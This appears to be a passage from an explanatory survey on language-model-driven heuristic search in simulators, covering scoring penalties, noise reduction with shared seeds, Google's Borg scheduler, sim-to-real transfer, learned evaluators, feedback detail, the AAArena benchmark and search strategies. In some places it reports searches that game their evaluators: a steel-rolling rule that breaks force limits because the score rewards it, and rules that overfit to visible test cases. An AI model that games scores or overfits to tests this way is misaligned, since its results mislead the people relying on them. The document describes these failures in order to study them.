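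With the same number of search steps, a search in a restricted language produced a cloud scheduler that saved 1.7 times as much as one from an unrestricted search. But restricting the decision can go too far. When the cache heuristic could only choose among eight files that a standard rule had already picked for removal, the best result was almost the same as the standard rule's.

### Near misses, hard limits and penalties

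If every invalid program scores zero, a program that crashes on its first line gets the same score as one that runs slightly too long. The slow program may contain a good idea and need only a small repair. In one of Cheng and colleagues' searches, a candidate for reordering database tables hit the 600-second time limit. After an automatic repair, it finished in 2.6 seconds and became the best program of the run. Cheng and colleagues recommend giving invalid programs a reduced score instead of zero, so that the search can keep what is useful in them.

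A score that penalises violations can still reward a heuristic for breaking a limit. Suppose the score is J − λv, where J is performance, v is the amount of violation and λ is the penalty per unit. If each unit of violation raises J by more than λ, the search will favour heuristics that break the limit.

This seems to have happened in a simulated steel mill. In *From Language Models to Control Policies* (Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote rules for rolling a hot slab of steel to a target thickness. A rule could earn up to 25 points each for the right temperature and grain size. Exceeding the machine's force or torque limit only reduced another part of the score, which ranged from −5 to 10. The best rule scored 60.9 on 81 test cases, against 46.7 for a simple hand-written rule, but it broke the limits 13 times, compared with 4 for the hand-written rule.

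If the limits must hold, a violation should make the candidate invalid. Cheng and colleagues did this for their cloud scheduler, where a single missed deadline ruled out a policy however much money it saved. A loop can still give partial credit if it records validity separately. Any valid candidate then ranks above any invalid one, invalid candidates rank by how close they came to being valid, and only a valid candidate can be kept as the champion.

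Combining several goals into one number raises a similar problem. For the table-reordering task, Cheng and colleagues used this score, where h is the share of text that the system can reuse from its cache and t is the running time in seconds:

score = 0.95h + 0.05 / (1 + t)

Cutting the running time from 3 seconds to 1 adds 0.0125 to the score, as much as raising h by about 1.3 percentage points. Whether that trade-off is sensible depends on how often the program runs and how much the extra reuse matters. Cheng and colleagues had trouble choosing such weights. For spreading work across chips, they settled on equal weights for balance and speed, and they list learning a researcher's preferences from examples as a problem for future work.

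### Comparing two noisy heuristics

Most simulators include random events, so a candidate can beat or lose to the champion by luck. In Cheng and colleagues' network simulator, the start times of data transfers varied by up to 10 milliseconds. GEPA, one of the three search frameworks they tested, compares programs on small samples before running the full test. It rejected 89–97% of proposals on this task, and Cheng and colleagues think noise made it reject good ones. They also had to keep other jobs off the machine when running time was part of the score.

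One recommendation is to evaluate each candidate several times and take the median, which limits the effect of a single unusual run. But the median can also hide rare disasters that affect the mean, so it is a poor choice if such disasters occur and the designer cares about average performance.

A cheaper way to reduce noise is to run both heuristics with the same random seeds and compare them seed by seed. If a seed produces a sudden rush of jobs, both schedulers face the same rush, and much of its effect cancels when we subtract one score from the other. The variance of the difference is

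Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

Suppose two heuristics' scores each have a standard deviation of 10, and so a variance of 100. With separate random seeds, the covariance is zero and the difference between the scores has a variance of 200. If shared seeds give the scores a correlation of 0.8, the covariance is 0.8 × 10 × 10 = 80, and the variance of the difference falls to 200 − 2 × 80 = 40. Averaging the difference over n pairs of runs divides either variance by n, so shared seeds give the same precision with a fifth as many runs.

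Suppose A is really 3 points better and we run each heuristic 40 times. With separate seeds, the standard error of the average difference is √(200/40), or about 2.2 points, so an advantage of 3 points could easily be luck. With shared seeds, the standard error is √(40/40), or 1 point, so the same advantage is fairly convincing.

When both heuristics' scores have the same variance, pairing multiplies the variance of their difference by 1 minus the correlation between them. A correlation of 0.2 therefore removes only a fifth of the variance, and a negative correlation makes the comparison noisier. The correlation can be low even with identical seeds if the heuristics use up random numbers at different rates. For example, if one scheduler makes an extra random choice, every later job may arrive at a different time. Giving job arrivals their own random number generator prevents this.

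Pairing makes the comparison more precise only for the kinds of cases the simulator produces. A loop that reuses the same few seeds can also overfit to them, so the final comparison needs new seeds.

### Google's data-centre scheduler

The heuristic that AlphaEvolve wrote for Borg, Google's data-centre scheduler, is the best-documented case of an AI system writing a heuristic in simulation and a company then using it at very large scale. Borg assigns incoming jobs to machines, and each job needs processor capacity and memory. If a machine runs out of memory while half its processors are idle, no new job can use those processors, which engineers call stranded.

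Novikov and colleagues treated this as bin packing with two kinds of space. For each machine, the heuristic calculates what share of the free processors and of the free memory the job would take, and combines the two:

c = processors required / processors free

m = memory required / memory free

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Borg gives the job to the machine with the highest score, though it takes other goals into account too. The last two terms add up to 2 when the job would take equal shares of both resources, and to more when the shares differ. The first two favour machines where the job takes up little of the free space. For a job that needs 2 processors and 8 GB of memory, for example, the formula gives these scores:

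| Free on the machine | c | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 processors, 32 GB | 0.25 | 0.25 | −2.5 |
| 2 processors, 8 GB | 1 | 1 | −4 |
| 4 processors, 64 GB | 0.5 | 0.125 | −4.875 |

The job goes to the machine with 8 processors free, which would still have 4 GB of free memory for each free processor. On the machine with 64 GB free, the job would leave 2 processors and 56 GB free, and much of that memory could end up stranded. The machine that the job would fill exactly ranks between the other two, although best-fit would have chosen it.

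An early version of AlphaEvolve developed this formula from the rule Google was already using. Its simulator replayed historical snapshots of the jobs and machine capacity across Google's data centres. Novikov and colleagues then tested the formula on recent workloads and capacity that the search had not used, and it beat the existing rule. Google deployed the formula to all its data centres, where it recovers 0.7% of their computing resources, which would otherwise be stranded.

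The heuristic could do little damage because Borg first excludes every machine that is unavailable or can't run the job, and the formula only ranks the rest. A bad formula could have wasted capacity but could not have put a job on a machine without room for it. Google also preferred the formula to a deep reinforcement learning solution, partly because the formula performed better and partly because engineers could understand, debug and predict it.

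Novikov and colleagues report that measurements after deployment confirmed the simulator's results, but they don't give the simulated gain or explain how they separated the formula's effect from other changes in the data centres. The case is therefore good evidence that a simulated improvement carried over to real data centres, but not of how accurate the simulator was. Scheduling is also probably one of the easier tasks to simulate, since placing a job reduces the free processors and memory by known amounts.

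### When simulated success does not carry over

Robots are harder to simulate, because small errors in friction, timing or sensing can build up. Some simulations are still accurate enough to rank robot controllers correctly. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) tested five systems for controlling a robot arm, and they ranked in the same order in simulation as on the real robot. Four were neural networks trained on simulated demonstrations. The fifth was a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, which planned in code and called one of those networks, Galaxea 0.5, to grasp objects.

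The size of an advantage is harder to confirm than which method is better. On the real robot, the language-model agent succeeded in 29 of 45 episodes and Galaxea 0.5 alone in 24. The episodes were matched, so the two can be compared on those where only one succeeded. The agent was the one that succeeded in 10 of these, and Galaxea 0.5 in 5. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 30% of the time. In simulation the split was 10 to 2, and one at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time.

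It is easy to find neural networks that clearly fail when moved from simulation to reality. In *Precise Aggressive Aerial Maneuvers with Sensorimotor Policies* (2026), some drone controllers flew through a series of narrow gaps in simulation but failed in physical tests. The real drone failed at the second or third gap, even though its state after the first nearly matched the simulated drone's. One suggested cause is that the network's memory of its earlier observations differed between simulation and reality. Another is that the drone has little room to correct its path between gaps, so small mistakes matter more.

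*Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) describes an even larger loss. A reinforcement-learning agent trained in simulation did not transfer effectively to a physical version of its task. The physical task was difficult but possible, since an agent trained directly on it reached a human-normalised score of about 0.49.

These controllers are not written heuristics, but a loop can fit a written rule to its simulator just as closely. The Breakout policy, for instance, includes a 2-pixel correction for a one-step delay in the paddle's movement, and that correction would be wrong on hardware with a longer delay. A written rule may be easier to repair after such a failure because it is readable.

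*Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026) describes two common remedies that robotics teams use. They can vary the simulator's physical properties during training, so the controller has to work across a range of possible robots. They can also run the controller on the real robot, compare its movements with the simulated ones and correct the simulator. Many teams rely on one simulator because they know how well its results transfer, but this limits their research to what that simulator supports.

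### Janus and learned evaluators

If real tests are too expensive to run often, a loop can use their results to build a predictor and score candidates with that instead. But the search may move to candidates unlike those used to build the predictor, where its predictions may be wrong. Liu and colleagues trained a predictor on variants close to a natural fluorescent protein, then let a search maximise the predicted score. As the search moved further from the natural protein, the predicted score rose to about 5.6 while the measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9.

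The Janus system keeps changing its evaluators as the search proceeds. A language model writes them as short programs that take little compute to run, using knowledge of the subject. In battery charging, for example, one evaluator came to include terms for peak temperature and time spent at high charge. Janus then adjusts the numbers in each program to fit the real results collected so far. It judges an evaluator mainly by whether its few top-ranked candidates include the best ones known, since lower-ranked candidates will never get a real test.

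Several evaluators score each new candidate together. Janus decides which candidates deserve a real test with the formula

priority = w₁ps + w₂pu + w₃n

Here p is the predicted chance that the candidate is valid, s is its predicted score, u is the uncertainty in that score and n measures how different the candidate is from earlier ones. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ control how much the search favours likely winners, uncertain cases and new ideas. A candidate must pass the real test before it can become a parent of later programs or the retained champion. An evaluator's influence over similar candidates grows when it recommends good ones and shrinks when it recommends bad ones. Janus also sends some candidates for real testing without any prediction, in case all its evaluators make the same mistake.

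Liu and colleagues compared Janus with a similar search that had no cheap evaluators. They counted how many real tests each needed to reach 99% of the improvement that the ordinary search eventually achieved:

| Task | Ordinary search | Janus |
|---|---|---|
| Fast battery charging | 82 | 32 |
| Managing network queues | 222 | 100 |
| Splitting light by wavelength | 48 | 40 |
| Controlling a chemical reactor | 15 | 3 |
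| Delivering perishable goods | 29 | 5 |

The average reduction was 59.1%, and Janus finished with a better result in all five tasks. Changing the evaluators was important to these results. Without it, the final improvement fell from 656% to 430% in the light-splitting task and from 6.0% to 5.2% in the network task. Each method had only three runs per task, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain.

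The "real" tests in these experiments were themselves simulations, but slower and more detailed. Janus therefore reduces the number of slow simulations a search needs, but Liu and colleagues have not shown that its designs work better in a physical battery or reactor. The same method could use physical measurements in place of the slow simulator, which would address the transfer problem more directly.

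### Checking a heuristic before deployment

Readable code can be checked in ways other than running more simulations. Siboni and colleagues automatically audited 174 of their steel-rolling rules, taking a median of 0.05 seconds per rule. Part of the audit uses Z3, a program that can prove statements about code for every permitted input. Z3 proved that none of the rules would roll the steel too thin, exceed the permitted reduction in one pass or request a negative reduction.

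The best rule passed all of these checks but then got stuck in 5 of 42 new test cases with conditions outside the range used in the search. In one, it was rolling a 100 mm slab down to 2 mm. At 5.400015 mm, it had 3.400015 mm left to remove, which was 0.000015 mm more than the largest permitted reduction, so its final-pass step did not apply. Another part of the code selected a 0.5 mm reduction, which the simulator ignored because it was below the 1 mm minimum. Nothing changed, so the rule repeated the same selection until the episode ended.

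The audit missed this because its safety properties only prohibited actions, so a rule that does nothing satisfies all of them. Siboni and colleagues point out that one more requirement would have caught the error: if at least 1 mm remains and the machine can remove 1 mm, the rule must specify removing at least 1 mm.

The audit program had bugs of its own. An early version wrongly reported that 22 rules broke the safety or output limits, because its model of the permitted actions differed from the simulator's. Its proofs of another property for 63 rules were invalid because they used out-of-date values for code that the program could not interpret. Siboni and colleagues fixed these errors before the final audit and conclude that such tools need tests too.

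To reduce the risk of relying on one rule, Siboni and colleagues also ran four rules in the simulator for each new job and used whichever did best. The number of failed cases fell from five to one when the four rules came from the same search as the best one, and to zero when they came from a larger set. This works only if the simulator is right about the job, and they did not test any of the rules on a real mill.

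## What should the evaluation tell the agent?

A score is enough to decide which candidate to keep, but it does little to help the agent write the next one. Codex fixed Weng's Breakout policy by looking at videos and traces, because the score didn't show that the ball was repeating the same path. Evaluators can also return results for each instance, error messages and written diagnoses. More detail usually makes a failure easier to explain, but it also reveals more about the test cases, and an agent can use that to write rules that work only on those cases.

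### What each kind of feedback adds

The two bin-packing sequences from the first section show both effects. The bins hold 10 units, and the sequences are 5, 7, 3, 5 and 5, 6, 3, 4, 2. Suppose an agent submits best-fit and learns only that it needs 2.5 bins on average. First-fit has the same average, so the agent has no reason to prefer either rule and no hint about how to improve them.

Separate scores for each instance are more useful. Best-fit needs a third bin only for the second sequence, and first-fit only for the first. These scores show the agent that the rules fail on different sequences and that some combination might beat both, but not why they fail.

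A trace shows the reason. In the second sequence, best-fit leaves 1 unit free in each of the first two bins, and nothing can fill those gaps because every item is at least 2 units. The agent could keep best-fit but avoid leaving a gap of 1 whenever another bin has room. This rule packs each sequence into two bins. It also makes sense for other sequences with the same item sizes, and it resembles the principle that Herrmann and Pallez found in FunSearch's rules.

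But the trace also contains the sequences, so the agent could instead write a rule that uses best-fit when the second item is a 7 and first-fit when it is a 6. This rule also needs only two bins each time, though it captures nothing general about packing. Both rules get a perfect score, so the evaluator can't distinguish them. An agent that saw only the average would have found the second rule much harder to write.

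In a competitive game, the trace is a replay that includes the opponent's moves. An agent can use the replay to see how it lost and what a stronger player does differently.

Error messages pose less of this risk because they mostly concern the program, not the test cases. They can help the agent repair broken code that contains a good idea, as the Linux checker's messages did for some of the network rules. In one of Cheng and colleagues' searches for a way to order database transactions, repairing a candidate with a syntax error improved the final score by a factor of 1.1.

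An agent can also decide what to record. In *Evolving Loop Programs* (2026), an agent searches for better ways to run a fixed neural network. It writes its own code to collect intermediate values and changes that code as its ideas develop. If it finds that some values barely change between steps, for example, it may write a program that reuses them. The recording code must not affect the behaviour it measures.

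### How much detail helps?

Cheng and colleagues compared three levels of feedback on their cloud scheduler for spot machines:

| Feedback to the model | Cost reduction |
|---|---|
| Overall cost only | 7.7% |
| The five worst scenarios | 13.0% |
| Several measures for every recording of machine availability | 10.2% |

They conclude that the most detailed feedback caused overfitting. That is plausible, but the result would look the same if the model had missed the important cases in a long report. The test covers one task, and they don't report how much the results vary between runs. The result supports showing the agent where a policy does badly, but it can't establish that five cases is the right number in general.

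For problems with many test cases, they also recommend reporting each result separately. Their evidence is that GEPA, which uses such results, did best on four tasks of this kind. GEPA had the best average on all four with GPT-5, but with Gemini 3 Pro it was best on only one and tied for first on another. GEPA also uses a different method from the other two frameworks to select programs for revision, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of feedback.

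One way to make detailed feedback safer is to limit it to some of the cases. In the main cloud-scheduling experiment, the evaluator reported savings for each configuration and described patterns in machine availability, but it used only 30% of the recordings during the search. The final evaluation used the full set.

### Written diagnoses

A trace may be too long for a model to read in full, so many loops have a model summarise what went wrong, but the summary can omit important details. *MoMHa* (2026) tested three kinds of feedback while improving a scaffold, the code and instructions around a language model that let it act as an agent. On a text-classification task, the best scaffold reached 41.0% accuracy when the search used scores alone, 34.9% with scores and a written summary, and 57.0% with full traces. The summaries may have hidden which of several model calls had caused the failure.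 The full traces let the model find that call and repair it without rewriting everything else.

Written feedback did help in *JET* (2026), where a program that includes a language model evaluates other agent programs. Its diagnoses identify requirements and suggest edits. On the tasks used for adaptation, the average reward was 0.698 with these diagnoses and 0.658 with only a score. On held-out tasks, whose results are never fed back into the loop, the averages were 0.687 and 0.661. About two-thirds of the advantage carried over to new tasks. The rest may reflect fitting to the adaptation tasks, but it is small enough to be noise.

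These results don't necessarily conflict. A diagnosis that identifies a specific requirement gives the agent something to fix, while a vague summary may only distract it. *Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs* (2026) similarly links changes in the results to the parts of the program that changed. It argues that giving the model only a whole program and one score leaves it too much to interpret, especially if the model is small enough to run locally. Searches with this feedback were faster and found better programs.

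A model can also write its diagnosis as code. In *Heuristic Search as Language-Guided Program Optimization* (Yu, Yang and Fan, 2026), a second model writes short functions that measure properties of a solution. For delivery routes, such a function might measure how much spare time each vehicle has. The loop runs the functions on all the training solutions and reports each property's range, average, and values in the best and worst solutions. The model writing the next heuristic can then try to make the bad solutions more like the good ones.

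Yu and colleagues added this analysis to three existing methods and tested them on a delivery problem with time windows. It substantially improved Evolution of Heuristics and another method that relied mainly on scores. ReEvo, which already used written reflections, improved only slightly. Their full system also had a smaller advantage on the travelling salesman problem, where the goal is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. They suggest that there is less to analyse in this problem because it has no deadlines or other complex constraints.

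Some diagnoses cover the history of the search instead of a single run. Every ten iterations, the ShinkaEvolve framework summarises which strategies have worked and recommends what to try next. Cheng and colleagues found that this helped with assigning language models to shared processors. The summary showed that simple local improvements had stalled, and it steered the search towards a better method. But on a data-transfer problem, the summary recommended reusing network links to save money without accounting for the congestion this would cause, and the scores fell.

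Random variation makes such advice less reliable. If a few early programs score well by luck, the summary may list their features as recommendations for the rest of the search. Cheng and colleagues suggest running more iterations before using these summaries.

### Traces from a simulated factory

*LLM-Guided Heuristic Design from Simulation Traces* (Li and Li, 2026) uses the average score to choose between candidates and a trace to decide what to change. The simulated factory has three production lines, each with three workstations, a quality check and two automated vehicles. The heuristic chooses a line for each product, ranks the transport jobs, assigns vehicles and decides when they should recharge. Its score, from 0 to 100, combines eight measures, such as on-time orders, production cost and vehicle use.

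Each candidate runs ten times with different random events, using new random seeds for each candidate to avoid overfitting to a few seeds. The simulator then replays the worst run and records it in a database of orders, queues, vehicle movements and breakdowns. A manager agent searches this database for bottlenecks and proposes several changes, usually three or four. Separate editing agents write these changes as new candidates, and the best one replaces the champion if its average score is higher.

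The best search used Gemini 3.1 Pro and began with a policy that scored 62.49. In the trace, vehicles rarely recharged until their batteries ran out, and they often travelled a long way empty. The agents made idle vehicles recharge earlier and prefer nearby jobs, which raised the score to 70.28.

The next traces showed few finished products and delays in sending faulty ones back for rework. The agents gave priority to jobs near the end of the line, and by the fifth round the score was 75.98. Eventually this priority became too strong, and the first workstations waited for material while vehicles cleared the later stages. Rebalancing the priorities raised the score to 78.61 in the eighth round, and the last two rounds did not improve it.

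The best conventional methods scored about 63, and on all 100 test seeds the final policy beat the three that Li and Li selected for comparison. It stayed ahead when they added random equipment faults. But the conventional methods could not control charging, which gave the agents an important advantage. One of the eight measures, worth 9 of the 100 points, is the share of charges that vehicles start before their batteries run out.

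A better test of the traces is to remove them. These are average final scores over five searches:

| Version | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 77.51 | 72.84 |
| No trace database | 76.16 | 69.28 |
| Only one candidate per round | 73.65 | 66.22 |

Without the database, the agents still received summaries of the main performance measures, which were enough for Gemini to keep about nine-tenths of its improvement over the starting policy. GPT-5.4 mini kept about two-thirds, which fits the argument that weaker models need more help interpreting results. For both models, however, the scores of individual searches with and without the database overlap. Removing the database also stopped the heuristics from using past data to estimate their own parameters, so the traces may account for only part of the difference.

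Trying several candidates in each round made a larger difference than the traces. The search stops after three rounds without improvement, so with only one candidate per round, three bad ideas in a row can end it early. Li and Li also point out that the worst run may not represent normal conditions. An agent that studies only that run could spend its time on a rare problem.

### AAArena

In AAArena, a benchmark that Yang and colleagues released in October 2026, the agent has to choose its own feedback. The benchmark has 12 games from an annual programming competition at Tsinghua University and 1,920 programs that people wrote to play them. The agent gets the rules, the leaderboard and the code of the program ranked 40th. It can play against the other programs but can't read their code.

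Each run has two budgets. The first is 128 units for small matches, which use one unit per opponent, allow up to eight opponents at a time, and return detailed replays. The second is 16 full-pool evaluations, which test the agent's program against the whole archive for that game and return a rating, a rank and the result against each opponent. Tokens, time and code edits are unlimited.

The ratings use the Elo scale, which is best known from chess. A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half, and the expected score of a program rated r against an opponent rated q is

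expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((q − r) / 400))

Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5, and a lead of 200 points gives about 0.76. The opponents' ratings stay fixed, and the new program gets the rating at which its expected total score matches its actual total. The calculation adds one imaginary draw so that a program with a perfect record doesn't get an infinite rating. The final result is the highest rating from any full-pool evaluation.

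Yang and colleagues tested seven models three times on each game and took the median result. These are the ranks of the three that finished first most often:

| Game | Human programs | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Sol | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacman | 44 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| SnakeGo | 141 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Rollman | 64 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MoneCraft | 112 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AntWar | 114 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| LostSpace | 111 | 1 | 7 | 2 |
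| AquaWar | 170 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Generals | 197 | 10 | 13 | 17 |
| Dorado | 323 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Miracle | 253 | 6 | 20 | 26 |
| LOTA | 200 | 15 | 22 | 22 |
| AntWar2 | 191 | 5 | 34 | 9 |

Opus 5.5 came first in six games, Qwen 3.8 in three, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in two each, and LongCat 2.0 in one. Opus ran in Claude Code and the rest in Codex, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of its tools. The models also used very different amounts of computation, from 260 million tokens for GPT-6 Sol to 1,454 million for Qwen 3.8.

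The table lists the games from shortest to longest rules, as written in a common formal language. At least one model topped five of the first six games but only one of the last six. Long rules may be harder to turn into a working strategy, but length is generally a poor measure of difficulty. The rules of Go, for example, are less than half as long as those of Pacman, the simplest game in the table.

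The final ranking used the same opponents as the full-pool evaluations during development, so the agents could study those opponents while writing their programs. A first place therefore doesn't show that a program would beat new opponents.

### From rank 41 to rank 2 in Dorado

The game Dorado shows how the agents used this feedback. Two players each defend a base, recruit heroes and send them to mine gold, which pays for more heroes and upgrades. A player wins by destroying the opponent's base. If both bases survive, the players' gold and the value of their heroes decide the winner.

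GLM-5.3 began at rank 41. Its early revisions changed how the policy fought, so that it attacked only weakened bases and called every living hero home when its own base was in serious danger. These changes moved it up to rank 35.

The larger problem was in the mines. A mine produces gold at the rate of its best miner, so a second hero there adds nothing. The program sometimes sent several heroes to the same mine, and it also counted dead heroes as still working. GLM-5.3 corrected the count and penalized sharing a mine, and the policy reached rank 29. A stronger penalty brought it to rank 18, and tracking when each mine was open brought it to rank 14.

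The biggest single gain, 147.7 rating points, came from spending upgrades on two core heroes while preserving the income from mining. That is enough for an expected score of about 70% against an opponent at the old rating, and it moved the policy to rank 3. GLM-5.3 later let one hero counterattack after prolonged enemy aggression, which moved the policy to rank 2.

Other ideas failed badly. A team of four heroes dropped the policy to rank 46, and using an ability called Sacrifice unconditionally dropped it to rank 43. GLM-5.3 went back to its best version before trying something else. Yang and colleagues did not test each change separately, but an agent can find errors like the mining ones in a replay and would probably miss them if it saw only a list of losses.

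### Which feedback helped in AAArena?

To test this more directly, Yang and colleagues varied the feedback they gave GLM-5.3 in three games. They first told it only whether the program had won, instead of giving it detailed replays. The full-pool evaluations stayed the same.

| Game | With replays | Win or no win |
|---|---|---|
| Pacman | 2,236 (rank 1) | 1,710 (rank 11) |
| AntWar | 1,119 (rank 9) | 881 (rank 22) |
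| Miracle | 1,528 (rank 15) | 1,461 (rank 23) |

Ratings were higher with replays in all three games, but the size of the benefit is uncertain because results vary a lot between runs. GLM-5.3 seems to have had the same feedback in the main experiment as in this test's replay condition, yet its median rating in AntWar was 1,464 in the main experiment, 345 points higher than with replays in this test. In Miracle, its median rating in the main experiment was 1,437, lower than in this test's run without replays.

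The next test compared four ways of choosing opponents: letting the agent choose, drawing them at random, always playing the top four, and starting at rank 30 and working upwards. Working upwards did best in Pacman and AntWar, and the agent's own choices did best in Miracle. Playing only the top four was worst in every game. Yang and colleagues suggest that repeated mismatches give the agent less useful feedback. A weak program may lose to all four whether or not its latest change helped.

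They also varied the number of opponents in each batch. Four worked best in Pacman and Miracle, and two in AntWar. With a budget of 128 units, an agent can play 64 batches of two or 16 batches of eight. Larger batches show how a program does against more kinds of opponent, but they leave fewer chances to test a repair.

The tests of opponent choice and batch size share one condition, in which the agent chooses its opponents and plays them in batches of four. In Pacman, this condition produced a rating of 2,097 in one test and 2,704 in the other. Working upwards beat the agent's own choices by only 31 points in that game, so the difference could easily be luck. Together, the tests cover one model and three games, too few to settle the best number of opponents or the best way to choose them.

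An agent may also learn from games it didn't play. In another test, GLM-5.3 could view 128 replays of matches between the archived programs, but no replays of its own program's matches. It still had 16 full-pool evaluations of its own program. Its rank improved from 10 to 1 in Pacman, from 41 to 19 in AntWar and from 27 to 15 in Miracle.

In the main experiment, GLM-5.3 had reached rank 5 in AntWar and rank 26 in Miracle with its own replays. Yang and colleagues take the Miracle result as a sign that other players' games can help an agent that has stopped improving. But GLM-5.3 also reached rank 15 in Miracle with its own replays in the earlier feedback test, so the improvement may be another difference between runs. The AntWar result suggests that an agent can miss its own mistakes if it watches only other players.

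Finally, they continued GLM-5.3's runs in four games where it had fallen short, tripling both budgets to a total of 384 small-match units and 48 full-pool evaluations. Its best programs for Generals and LOTA did not improve, staying at ranks 17 and 22. It rose from rank 26 to 19 in Miracle and from 9 to 6 in AntWar2. Opus 5.5 had ranked higher in all four games with the original budget, so the amount of feedback was probably not the main limit for GLM-5.3.

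## How should the loop choose what to try next?

The simplest way to search is to keep the best program so far and repeatedly revise it, as GLM-5.3 did in Dorado. Many systems instead store dozens of programs and use detailed rules to choose which one to revise and which others to show the model. These rules affect only what goes into the model's next prompt and how many tokens each candidate uses.

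### Revising one champion

*Scale and Selection* (2026) uses a plain champion loop to improve the scaffold of an agent that moves a simulated robot arm. The first champion is a human-written scaffold. In each round, a second agent looks for one general cause of failure and makes one change to fix it. The loop tests the changed version on the same tasks and random seeds as the champion, and the better version becomes the champion for the next round. The second agent also sees why recent changes were rejected, so that it doesn't propose them again. A full search takes 30 rounds.

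A loop like this can get stuck, because it rejects any change that lowers the score now, even one that would help later. One of the Berkeley searches found such a change while spreading a language model's work across chips. The change was a zigzag pattern, which deals out the pieces of work in one direction and then back in the other. Cheng and colleagues describe how the pattern sometimes made the balance worse at first. It helped only when later candidates used it at several stages of the algorithm, and a strict champion loop could have discarded it before then.

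In tests on packing circles into a square, *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) found that always revising the best program worked well at first but soon stopped helping. Picking programs at random, with better ones more likely to be picked, kept producing improvements.

Another remedy is to start again with a different algorithm. Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*, built a search called FlashEvolve from attempts of up to six turns each. Most attempts revise the best program so far and stop after two turns without progress. If an attempt fails to beat the best program, the next one is a restart, in which the model sees the best program's score and a one-line description of it, but not its code, and must write a substantially different algorithm. The stopping and restarting rules use only scores, so they need no extra model calls.

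### Why searches lose variety

Language models also tend to repeat themselves. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) asked a model to change a small program that controlled an agent on a grid, 300 times in a row. They accepted every valid change and gave the model no scores. They then reduced each program to a skeleton that kept its loops and branches but left out details such as left or right.

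In 87% of the chains, more than 93% of the changes led to a skeleton that had already appeared. Such a chain of 300 changes therefore produced at most about 20 different skeletons, and many chains went back and forth between a few programs. Different prompts and models changed how quickly this happened but didn't prevent it. The random mutation usually used in genetic programming didn't cause comparable repetition.

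A real loop gives the model scores, traces and a history of failed ideas, so it may repeat itself less. But the experiment suggests that asking for another change is a poor way to get a new kind of program. ShinkaEvolve addresses this by comparing each new program with earlier ones and rejecting near-copies, using a language model to judge novelty. In the circle-packing tests, this worked much better than accepting every program.

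### Keeping several lines of search

A population of many programs can still lose its variety if one early success produces most of the later candidates. Dividing the population into groups, called islands, slows this loss. The search takes parents from one island at a time and puts their offspring back in the same island. Occasionally it moves some programs between islands so that good ideas can spread. Pirazzini and Lange (2026) used four islands in *Discovering Practical Algorithms for Least Squares using Language Models* and moved a tenth of the programs every 40 generations.

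Islands can all end up with the same kind of program. An archive can prevent this by keeping the best program of each kind. *LEVI* (Tanveer, 2026) describes each program with a list of numbers, such as its number of loops, the complexity of its branching and its scores on individual instances. It divides the space of possible descriptions into 50 cells and assigns each new program to the nearest one. The program is kept only if the cell is empty or it scores higher than the program already there. An unusual program can therefore survive with a mediocre score, while a near-copy of the best program has to outscore the original.

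The search still has to choose a parent from the archive. LEVI makes the probability of choosing a program proportional to e^(f/T), where f is the program's score and T controls how strongly the search favours high-scoring programs. If one program scores 1 point higher than another, it is about 2.7 times as likely to become a parent when T is 1, and about 7.4 times as likely when T is 0.5.

GEPA instead keeps each program that is best on at least one instance. This can help in the earlier bin-packing example, where first-fit and best-fit have the same average but each does better on one of the two sequences. A champion loop would keep only one of them, while GEPA would keep both and let the model revise either. GEPA would drop a rule that was best on neither sequence. This method needs a score for each instance, so it doesn't work if the evaluator returns only one overall score.

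Tree search addresses the risk of deleting a weak program that is a few revisions away from being a strong one. It keeps every program as a node in a tree, with the program's revisions as its children. To choose what to revise, it starts at the root and repeatedly moves to the child with the highest value of

q + λ√(ln(N + 1) / n)

Here q is the best score found in that branch, rescaled from 0 to 1, N is the number of visits to the parent, and n is the number of visits to the child. The second term favours branches that the search has rarely visited. *CogMCTS* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts λ at 0.1 and reduces it steadily to zero.

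Suppose the search has visited a parent 42 times. Branch A has a q of 0.90 and 40 visits, and branch B has a q of 0.82 and 2 visits. With λ at 0.1, A's value is 0.931 and B's is 0.957, so the search tries B. Halfway through the budget, λ is 0.05. With the same q's and visit counts, A's value would be 0.915 and B's would be 0.889, so the search would try A.

ReEvo, from 2024, adds written reflection to an ordinary population. The model compares two parents with different scores and explains why one does better. It then uses this short-term reflection to write a new heuristic that combines the parents. ReEvo also condenses these short-term reflections into a long-term one, which guides changes to the best heuristic. Without the long-term reflection, each prompt would contain only a couple of programs and nothing learned from the rest of the search. Wang and colleagues combine both kinds of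 reflection with their tree.

The reflections use up model calls. *SimpleEvol* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which ReEvo made about 1,300 calls to produce at most 820 heuristics, while Evolution of Heuristics made 828 calls.

### OpenEvolve, GEPA and ShinkaEvolve

OpenEvolve is an open-source version of AlphaEvolve. In the Berkeley experiments, OpenEvolve, GEPA and ShinkaEvolve all used islands, but they chose and tested programs differently:

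| | OpenEvolve | GEPA | ShinkaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of parent | A mix of exploration, good programs from the archive and random picks | Programs that do best on different instances | Weighted towards good programs, with bonuses for novelty and for having few offspring |
| Testing | Full test for every candidate | Small sample first, then the full test if the candidate improves | Only valid programs can become parents |
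| Cost of an iteration | One model call | About one model call and 6–11 evaluations | One model call, plus 12 more every ten iterations |

Cheng and colleagues ran OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and GEPA on ten tasks with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, using 100 iterations per run and three repeats. They report that OpenEvolve did best in nine of the 20 combinations of task and model, ShinkaEvolve in eight and GEPA in six, with one tie between two frameworks. These counts add up to 23, but 20 combinations with one two-way tie can only give 21. By their published averages, OpenEvolve did best in ten combinations, GEPA in seven and ShinkaEvolve in four.

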